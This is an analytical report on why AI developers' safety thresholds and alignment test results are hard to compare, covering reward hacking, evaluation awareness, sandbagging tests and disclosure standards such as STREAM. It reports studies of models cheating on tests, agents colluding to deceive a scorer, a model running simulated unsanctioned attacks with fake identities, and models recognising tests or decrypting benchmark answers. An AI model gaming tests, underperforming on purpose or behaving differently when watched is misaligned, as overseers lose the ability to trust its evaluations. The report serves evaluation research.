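| **Best score on each criterion combined** | **54%** | **39%** |

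Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their danger thresholds. None stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable, and none gave a measurable standard for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. The researchers also found that xAI had included specific thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

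The low scores partly reflect the benchmark, which the researchers describe as aspirational. The researchers measured whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works, so a company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set that threshold far too high. Small differences, such as Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind, mean little because the scoring scale jumps from 25% to 50% to 75% in the middle. AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

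Anthropic and Google DeepMind have replaced the framework versions that SaferAI scored, so the table shows where things stood in 2025. Vague thresholds still matter, partly because California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks. A violation is hard to establish if nobody outside the company can tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

### Whether developers should share thresholds

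Developers make some of the best arguments for common thresholds. Google DeepMind writes that certain protections have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. A criminal who cannot use one company's model for an attack can turn to a model from a company with a higher threshold. For models that can automate AI research, Google DeepMind recommends security level 4 but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. Common thresholds with a fixed baseline would also prevent the gradual drift in the example above, in which each new model looked only slightly more dangerous than the last. SaferAI warns that if companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards could weaken across the industry.

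The main objection to common thresholds is that the threat models are immature. Cohere excludes risks from autonomous AI systems, arguing that studies of these risks lack clear threat models and developed methods. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory. If the industry had fixed common thresholds in 2024, it might have locked in categories that developers have since split, moved or dropped.

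Different products may also need different thresholds. OpenAI adapts its testing to the access users will have, for example by fine-tuning a model if it plans to release the weights. A level of ability that is manageable behind a monitored service may be unacceptable in a model that anyone can download and modify. Supporters could answer that the ability threshold can stay the same while the required protections vary with the form of release. That would work for biology and hacking, where the ability can be described without mentioning the product. It works less well for Google DeepMind's automation threshold, which refers to the work of Google's own teams.

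A common minimum could also discourage companies from exceeding it. Companies that negotiate a shared standard may settle on what the least willing member will accept, and a company with a stricter threshold would then bear extra costs that its rivals had formally agreed were unnecessary. By SaferAI's scores, a standard at the median of 18% would require about half of what Anthropic and OpenAI had already written down.

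Developers could share thresholds for reporting while keeping their own thresholds for action. Each would answer the same question about every new model, such as whether it enables people with basic training to produce a particular known chemical or biological agent, compared with the tools available in 2021. The permitted answers would be "yes", "no" and "we cannot rule it out", so readers would no longer have to translate between "High", "Critical" and "Tracked". Developers would still have to agree on the wording, the test and the evidence needed for a "no". Hacking is the easiest area to start with, because a working exploit is a clear result. Developers do not yet agree that manipulation belongs in a safety framework at all.

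## Comparing results on alignment

Most of the thresholds above concern what a model can do. Developers also publish how often a model lies, cheats or ignores a restriction, and these rates are harder to compare than ability scores. Testers can keep trying to raise an ability score until it stops rising, but a tendency has no such maximum to aim for. Readers want to know the rate in ordinary use, but nobody has a complete list of the situations that users will create.

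Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives advice on designing, running and reporting these tests. It acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", the company means the model scored better on tests someone built. The claim is only as sound as those tests, and Anthropic says good ones are hard to build.

The advice defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. This definition excludes capability tests, which many other sources also call safety evaluations, so two developers' "safety scores" may not be the same kind of result. A simple rate also leaves out severity, so a model that takes a harmless shortcut in ten of 100 runs scores worse than a model that destroys a customer's data in one.

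Anthropic wants tests to cover both users who seek to cause harm and users who could come to harm by accident, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful requests and badly on questions like the one about dosage, so its overall score depends on how many of each the developer included.

### How one model gets several rates

The mix of scenarios can even reverse a ranking. Suppose developers A and B both measure cheating on programming tasks. Some of the tasks are impossible, so an honest model would have to report failing them.

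| Share of runs with cheating | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 1% | 5% |
| Impossible tasks | 30% | 15% |
| Test in which 10% of tasks are impossible | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Test in which 50% of tasks are impossible | 15.5% | 10.0% |

A's model looks better on one test and worse on the other. Which mix is closer to real use depends on the customer, so neither is wrong.

Small changes to a scenario can have large effects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Of the agents that saw accepted work in which a teammate had cheated, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated,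 compared with 2% of the others.

A developer that tests one agent at a time would miss this effect. Agents do work in groups, sometimes without permission. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer.

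The wording of instructions also affects results. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Two developers who word their instructions differently could therefore disagree about how much each model cheats and which cheats most.

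The scaffold determines what a model has the opportunity to do. A model without access to files cannot tamper with the grader's files, and a longer run gives it more chances to misbehave. If a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, it will break a rule in about 2% of 20-step runs and 39% of 500-step runs.

Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute counts a run as cheating if the model leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. Under the Institute's definition, the deletion might count only if the rules had put the file off limits.

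Developers usually have a judge model read transcripts using a written rubric. When the behaviour is rare, the judge's errors can hide most of the difference between two models. Suppose a judge catches 80% of real cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. It would flag 2.8% of runs from a model that cheats in 1% of them, and 5.9% from a model that cheats in 5%. The second model cheats five times as often, but its measured rate is only about twice as high.

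Published audits of cheating on hacking tasks differ by far more than that. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs, and cites another study that found it in 3.4% of successful runs and an audit by NIST, the American standards agency, that found it in 0.3% of logs. The audits covered different models and calculated their rates from different totals, so differences between the judges explain only part of the gap. NIST warns that its figures show what its current review tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. The British institute likewise treats its rates as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

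### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A single tester can remove some of these differences by running the same scenarios on several developers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each company ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of these models are now well out of date.

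Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more often. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

As on capability tests, error rates depend on how refusals are counted. A model that refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong is wrong on 10% of all questions but 33% of those it answered. A customer who needs an answer every time may prefer a model that a more cautious customer would reject.

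Each company used the same scenarios and graders for both companies' models, so readers could compare the models within one company's half of the exercise. They could not combine the halves, because the companies used different tests. Each company had also developed its tests mainly on its own models, which it knew much better. A scenario that Anthropic wrote to expose a known weakness in Claude might miss a weakness peculiar to OpenAI's models. If Anthropic had already trained Claude to avoid the Claude weakness, the scenario would also make Claude look better than it should.

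### Petri, an open tool for simulated scenarios

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025, which let outsiders run the same kind of test. A tester writes a short description of a situation. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the output of any tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic first used Petri to test 14 models from several developers, with 111 descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the best behaved.

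Petri keeps the starting descriptions, the auditor and the judge the same for every model. The conversations still differ, because the auditor reacts to what each model does. That makes the scenarios more natural, but one model may face more temptation than another. Two teams that both use Petri but choose different auditors or judges also cannot assume that their results are comparable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used the tool before GPT-6 Astra's release to check whether the model would attack real systems outside the permitted targets during a hacking test, as several AI systems had done in the preceding months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Among other things, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers. Language models simulated everything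 outside Astra, so nobody was harmed. The institute turned off the cyber filters, as it had in its capability tests.

All three models come from OpenAI, so the September result shows a trend within one company and does not rank Astra against its rivals. The result is easier to interpret because the institute told the model that it was doing a cyber evaluation, so a model that recognised the test had only read its instructions. However, the model's beliefs about whether the systems outside the test were real could distort the result.

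### Gray Swan's tracker

The widest recent comparison is a public one. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
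|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan held the scenarios and the definition of cheating constant. Faisal reports that it also repeated each variant five times in 11 simulated environments. This avoids the biggest obstacles to comparing developers' own reports. The results for individual models are more useful than a ranking of companies would be, because cheating rates among Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

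Only the large gaps between models are convincing. The gap of about 55 points between the two Gemini models at either end of Google's range is far too large to blame on chance. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by only 3.3 points, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If each scenario has one variant, five repeats give 125 runs per model, so the 95% margin on the difference between the two is nearly 4 points, and Astra's 0.8% is a single run.

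Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though they don't suggest that the results are wrong.

Every model received the same 25 scenarios, but some may have been better than others at recognising them as tests. Testers cannot control this difference by making the test uniform.

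### When a model suspects a test

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specialises in studying deception, ran into this problem with GPT-5.5. To test for sandbagging, it had to give the model a reason to do badly, so it created a context in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another, so its answers showed almost no sign of sandbagging. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples with the threat, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples.

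The threat that made the test possible also seems to have made it recognizable as a test. A model that wanted to protect itself might underperform when it believed the threat but answer honestly when it suspected a trap, so reassuring scores could reflect that suspicion rather than a general tendency to answer honestly.

The 99.6% score is still somewhat reassuring. If the 52% figure also holds for that task, the other 48% of samples showed no clear suspicion. Even if all the wrong answers were in that group, GPT-5.5 failed on less than 1% of those samples. However, the model may have recognised some tests without writing this down.

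Outsiders could not have assessed any of this without the reasoning records, which OpenAI has shared with Apollo and METR since GPT-5. If a rival developer withheld its model's reasoning, an evaluator could report the same perfect score without a warning, and the rival's result would look better only because nobody could check the model's reasoning.

Different levels of awareness can also separate two models that have the same tendencies. Suppose that a model cheats at rate r when it takes the situation as real and at rate t when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in a share a of runs. Its measured rate is then

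measured rate = (1 − a) × r + a × t

Developers A and B run identical scenarios:

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats when it takes the situation as real (r) | 20% | 20% |
| Cheats when it suspects a test (t) | 2% | 2% |
| Share of runs in which it suspects a test (a) | 10% | 60% |
| **Measured rate** | **18.2%** | **9.2%** |

B's model appears half as likely to cheat, although customers who use either model for real work would see the same 20%.

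### Why nobody can yet correct for awareness

Solving the formula for r would correct for awareness, but it requires knowing a and t for each model, and developers measure awareness in different ways. Anthropic's investigators look inside the model with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by this measure, awareness affected 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. Apollo's 52% for GPT-5.5 came from reading what the model wrote, so comparing it with the 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't show which model is more aware.

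Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about which way evaluation awareness shifts Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or by how much. Readers cannot work out from the prevalence figure alone how far to adjust the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

An analyst could discard every run in which the model showed suspicion, but this works only if suspicion is detected reliably. If only half of the suspicious runs of B's model were caught, the remaining runs would give a rate of 12.3%, still well below 20%. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative. Suppose half the scenarios offer an obvious temptation, on which an unsuspecting model would cheat 35% of the time, and half offer a subtle one, on which it would cheat 5% of the time. The true average is 20%, but if the model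 recognises only the obvious scenarios as tests, discarding those runs would give a "corrected" rate of 5%.

Awareness of being tested may not make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

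Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's objective changed the results substantially. A false objective moved the results in the opposite direction from the true one. For instance, a model told that a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in real work.

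If suspicion in the example above raised cheating to 30% instead of lowering it to 2%, A's model would score 21% and B's 26%, and the ranking would reverse. An analyst who knew only that B's model was more suspicious could not tell whether its published rate was too low or too high.

OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which is probably the best approach available to a developer. It doesn't require guessing what a model believes. But it does require records of real use, which outsiders rarely have, and two developers could disagree about which real situations are comparable with the test.

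Developers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising tests. When Anthropic did this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. An outside evaluator would need access to the model's internals to repeat this, and the intervention may affect more than the model's ability to recognise tests.

For now, readers can learn more from separate figures than from one adjusted rate. A developer could publish the rate for all runs, the rates for runs with and without signs of suspicion, and the method it used to sort the runs. If all three rates are similar, suspicion is less likely to explain a difference between two models, though suspicion that the method missed could still affect the result.

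### Public scenarios or secret ones

Results from a public test are the easiest to compare, because any developer can run the test and critics can examine it. If the test were public, readers could check whether the agent that deleted another team's file had been told who was using the file, and decide for themselves whether deleting it was cheating.

But developers can also train on public scenarios, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. A company that finds its model lying in a test will try to fix the problem, and if its training examples resemble the test, the score may improve more than the behaviour does. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a related objection to Anthropic's report on Claude 4, arguing that a company that runs the same tests throughout training can expect the released model to pass most of them. nostalgebraist asks whether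 the report would have looked much different if the model had been deceptive.

Leaked test material is a bigger problem for alignment tests than for capability tests. A model that has memorised the answer to one chemistry question still has to know chemistry to answer a new one. Behaving honestly in a familiar scenario takes no special skill, so a model can pass an alignment test without behaving honestly in other situations.

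Models can also recognise public tests by name. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the public web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A model that can identify a search benchmark could presumably recognise a well-known alignment scenario, especially if papers and blog posts had discussed it.

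Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private for this reason. It publishes results for each model and environment, so readers can at least see whether one environment accounts for a poor score. They cannot check whether the hidden instructions were fair or whether the scenarios favour one company's style of agent. Scenarios also become less secret as they are used. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the scenarios to those servers, and the developer could find them in its records. A promise not to keep or train on them helps, but outsiders cannot easily verify it.

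An evaluator could get some of the benefits of both by writing a large set of scenarios, splitting it at random and publishing one half. Because the split is random, a model should cheat about equally often on the two halves. Suppose a later model cheats in 2% of runs on the public half and 12% on the secret half. With 500 independent runs on each, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the gap would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the public scenarios or recognised them. The secret half would then provide the fairer comparison.

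The evaluator would have to replace secret scenarios as they leaked and rerun older models on the new ones. A second organisation should inspect the secret half, since the public cannot. Dividing the scenarios at random cannot make different models equally aware of being tested, however, because a model that recognises tests in general will recognise both halves. Equal scores on the two halves would therefore be good evidence that the model was not trained on the published scenarios, but weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

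## Standards for what a model report must disclose

If every developer reported its model version, prompts, budget and other test conditions in the same way, readers could at least see where two tests differed. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for how model reports describe benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and cite the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials as a precedent.

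### STREAM's 28 criteria

| Group | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test is about, the scores that would rule it in or out, and an example question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and how the graders worked and how well they agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards, and the methods for drawing out ability |
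| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and who the people were, or the reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions about risk, results that would have changed them, forecasts, time allowed for interpretation before release, and disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so a single test rarely has to meet all 28.

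A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for also meeting a further one. For the number of questions, the minimum is to state how many the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating the length of the original and how the developer chose the part. Hypothetical developer B, which ran 80 of 100 hacking tasks, would have to state the total and explain how it chose the 80. For the answer format, full credit requires the developer to justify any departure from the test designer's recommended method, such as using the single-answer form of the Virology Capabilities Test.

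The information must be in the model report itself. If the experts' scores appear only in the benchmark's original paper, the developer gets no credit for them, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find the evidence in one place.

STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of testing. On some criteria, such as checking an automatic grader against human experts, a developer can earn full credit by admitting that it didn't do the work and explaining why. Deducting points for such admissions would give developers a reason to leave them out.

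### The same test, reported badly and well

Suppose that developer A tests a new model on 120 open-ended questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and treats a score of 50% as a warning sign. A could fill in STREAM's six criteria on elicitation and performance in either of these ways:

| Criterion | Poor entry | Entry that would earn full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "A recent version" | A version without refusal training, made from the released model; the two score within a point of each other on general biology |
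| Safeguards | "Reduced" | All filters off; the model still refused 4 questions after testers spent 30 hours rewording prompts |
| Elicitation | "Extensive, by our expert team" | 40 prompts compared on 30 other questions, and the chosen prompt printed in full; web search but no other tools; one answer per question; default randomness setting; limit of 20,000 tokens |
| Score | 48% | Mean of 48%, to show typical ability; best run 53%, because even one good answer could do harm |
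| Uncertainty | None | 95% interval from 40% to 56%, from five runs |
| Other conditions | None | 59% with a limit of 200,000 tokens; 31% for the released model with safeguards on |

The poor version would earn half a point out of six, for stating the score. A reader of it would probably accept that the model was below the warning level. The full version gives good reason to doubt this, because the model scored 59% with more tokens and even the interval for the main result includes 50%. A developer may therefore be reluctant to report this much unless its rivals do the same.

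STREAM requires the token limit only for full credit. A could leave out the limit and still earn half a point for elicitation by describing its prompts, tools and sampling method. The limit should be part of the minimum because it changed the invented score by 11 points and had large effects in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

A could also earn all six points for a poor test. It might use one untested prompt, allow 2,000 tokens, leave the safeguards on, and run no other conditions because the release date was close. If it reported all this in detail, along with the score and its uncertainty, it would meet the standard. Readers of the full report would know to give the result little weight, but those who saw only "six out of six" might think the model had passed a rigorous test.

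### What three developers disclosed in 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the results probably overstate how much the industry as a whole discloses.

For most tests, two of the three auditors separately judged each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to resolve disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. All three had also helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well, but a separate team would have better tested whether outsiders apply them the same way.

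For each criterion, the auditors recorded the best result achieved by any test in any report. They counted 23 criteria, treating each set of alternatives as one. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met at all. The unmet criteria included an example question, full details of elicitation, and concrete conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusions.

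Disclosure for individual tests was much worse than this combined best. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biological questions. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

Developers could have filled some of the gaps by copying one another. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human score but no intervals. Google's chart of six chemical and biological tests compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest.

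The lack of example questions mattered most for private tests. Anthropic described its 33-question bioweapons test as covering knowledge of biological weapons and specific steps towards making them. Readers could not tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. One redacted question would have made this much clearer while revealing little of the test.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the audit is a baseline and doesn't show whether the standard has changed what developers publish. More recent evidence suggests that large gaps remain. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk report, and two outside organisations published their own evaluations,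 but Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk report and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure observable at the time.

McCaslin and colleagues expect to update STREAM, and think it would be relatively straightforward to extend it to hacking and AI research. This would require new criteria as well as new examples, because none of the 28 existing criteria covers contamination, reward hacking or evaluation awareness, all of which can affect a long hacking test. STREAM's first version also excludes expert probing and uplift studies. NIST, the American standards agency, has begun to address uplift studies in a draft that it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

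### How other standards compare

The agency's main guidance on benchmarks is NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary standard. It was still a draft in January 2026, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments. It is for technical staff at any organisation that tests language models or agents. Unlike STREAM, it gives advice on testing as well as reporting, from choosing a benchmark to analysing results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its own guide on the draft. According to the Network, AI 800-2 covers elicitation, under the name "performance optimisation", and discusses scaffold design in more depth than the Network's guide.

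A second American draft has a much narrower scope. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes output filters and the rest of the software around it. A developer could therefore conform to the draft without describing its scaffold or all of its safeguards. The agency left whole systems for later because it considers documentation practices for them less mature. It plans to submit the finished text to the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards, so the narrow definition could spread to international standards.

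ISED, Canada's innovation department, sets out general principles for developers and outside evaluators. It asks them to state the test's purpose and method, the model's settings, and the result's uncertainty and limits. Evaluators should also disclose any relationship with the developer, which matters when a company pays for a test of its own model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose requiring authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to list every claim in their papers that an advanced model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. For each claim, authors would state its scope, the evidence needed to check it and how much of that evidence they disclose. A paper that only reported a score, without using it to argue for a release or a judgement about risk, would generally not need such a list.

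STREAM, the Canadian guidance and the NeurIPS proposal cover the seven conditions of a score to different degrees:

| Condition | STREAM | Canadian guidance | NeurIPS proposal, when evidence can be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Every version tested; for full credit, how it differs from the released one | Version and settings | Version identifier |
| Items | Number, format, an example, and the choice of any subset | Description of the questions | The questions, or substitutes for them |
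| Scoring | Scoring method, answer key and graders | Formula, graders' instructions and human checks | Grading rubrics |
| Elicitation | Methods; for full credit, detail on prompts and settings | Prompts and settings | Prompts and instructions for a rerun |
| Scaffold | Whether testers used one; a description for agents | More detail for complex systems | Code |
| Budget | Token or time limits, for full credit only | Not named | Whatever a rerun requires |
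| Safeguards | Which were on, and any attempts to bypass them | Not named as a test condition | Whatever a rerun requires |

The standards cover the budget least well, although it can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. The NeurIPS proposal is the most demanding in principle, because an outsider needs to know all seven conditions to repeat a test. But it would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, so a developer that published its model report on its own website could ignore it.

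### What developers have reason to keep secret

Developers may withhold details to prevent misuse, protect trade secrets or keep test questions out of training data. Withholding questions interferes least with comparison, because readers can compare two models without seeing the questions, as long as they know that both models answered the same ones. ISED advises evaluators to describe how they wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps to add synthetic examples. It also recommends withholding a large share of any test, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

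Elicitation is harder, because the details that readers need may be the ones an attacker would want. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes that developers disclose different information to different audiences:

| Tier | Who may see the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, main findings and limitations |
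| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and elicitation techniques such as scaffolds and fine-tuning |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators or government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets |

The Forum's tiers conflict with STREAM on elicitation. A developer that followed them would share its scaffold and fine-tuning methods only with trusted readers, while full credit under STREAM requires a detailed public account or an outside body's attestation. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted these techniques to be public, but says there was not enough agreement. It suggests that developers instead publish general principles, such as the use of tools, or the hours they spent on elicitation.

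Developer A could therefore publish the number of prompts it compared, its staff hours and the fact that it used web search, and show the winning prompt only to trusted readers. It could also safely publish its token limit, since an attacker would learn little from it. The Forum and STREAM broadly agree on example tasks. The Forum recommends publishing one question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed. None of the three reports in the 2025 audit did this.

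Under the Forum's approach, the right tier can also depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer may decide to publish little more than an overall risk level. This is sensible for security, but it makes the most dangerous models the hardest to compare publicly. A reader might get a full account of A's weaker model but only a risk level of "high" for B's stronger one. The Forum's proposal reflects the views of its member companies, which also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

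### Letting an outside body vouch for the details

STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of a model report without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. This option, called attestation, covers trade secrets as well as information that could help an attacker.

The value of an attestation depends on what the outside body is willing to state. A statement that it reviewed developer A's prompts and could not easily improve on them would be evidence that A had tried hard enough, while a statement that it received the prompts would show only that they exist. If the same body had also seen developer B's prompts, it could state whether the two set-ups were similar enough to compare, without revealing either one. Two bodies that each approved one developer's work could do this only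 if they shared what they had seen.

The outside body also needs enough time and expertise to judge the work, and should not depend on the developer for money or continued access. Outside testers already complain that they get too little time with new models. An attestation that an institute signs after three days could make a weak test look more reliable than it is.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would instead limit what authors can claim when they withhold evidence. Public evidence could support a claim in full. If authors showed sensitive evidence only to a confidential panel or approved auditors, they could make a strong but qualified claim. If they showed it to nobody, they could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release. Reviewers would check whether the evidence was really too sensitive to publish.

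This would give developers a reason to disclose more, whereas the broad exception in OpenAI's guidance lets evaluators omit details without weakening their claim. One drawback is that the most realistic test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may also be the hardest to share, even in confidence. Authors might replace it with a less informative test because they could publish the details and so make a stronger claim.

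### Would full disclosure make results comparable?

Suppose developer B gives its model the same 120 laboratory questions, uses the same grader and follows STREAM as fully as A. B's main result is 52%, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per question. A's main result is 48%, but its report shows that its model scored 59% with B's limit. If the other conditions match, the fairer comparison is between 59% and 52%, so A's model appears more capable even though its main result is lower.

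Readers can make this comparison only because A also ran the test with B's limit and reported the result. If A had stopped at 20,000 tokens, readers would know that the scores were not comparable, but not which model was better. STREAM requires developers to report major variations they tested, or to state that they tested none, but it does not specify any condition that every developer must test.

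With 120 questions, even the matched comparison's 7-point gap has a margin of error of up to about 13 points. An analyst could narrow that margin by comparing the models question by question, but none of STREAM's criteria requires results for individual questions.

Full disclosure would therefore show that two results are not comparable more often than it would make them comparable. Readers could still use it to avoid false rankings, and a regulator could ask for the one extra run needed to compare the results. STREAM should also be fairly easy to adopt. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of the criteria can be met in a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template.

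To make results comparable, developers also have to agree on how to run some of their tests. NIST recommends that each benchmark have standard rules on what agents may use, partly because this would make results from different evaluators easier to compare. ISED warns that overly rigid standards could encourage developers to game the tests, or discourage better methods. Developers could limit these risks by testing under one agreed set of conditions, plus any others they think are more informative.

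## Putting results in a form that machines can read

Developers publish model reports as PDFs or web pages, so a reader who wants to compare token limits across ten reports has to search each one for a figure it may not include. A machine-readable record stores each fact under a fixed label, such as `token_limit`. Software can then list every record that lacks the limit, or find every result on a given test obtained using more than 10 million tokens.

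Software also needs consistent names. Reuel and colleagues point out that one model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources, which a program would treat as three models. Tests need version numbers too, because results from before and after a grader is fixed are not comparable. Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests, asks contributors in its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* to state the version number whenever a change creates a new version.

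### Every Eval Ever

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format for test results and a public database of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors had converted these results from 31 formats. The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation.

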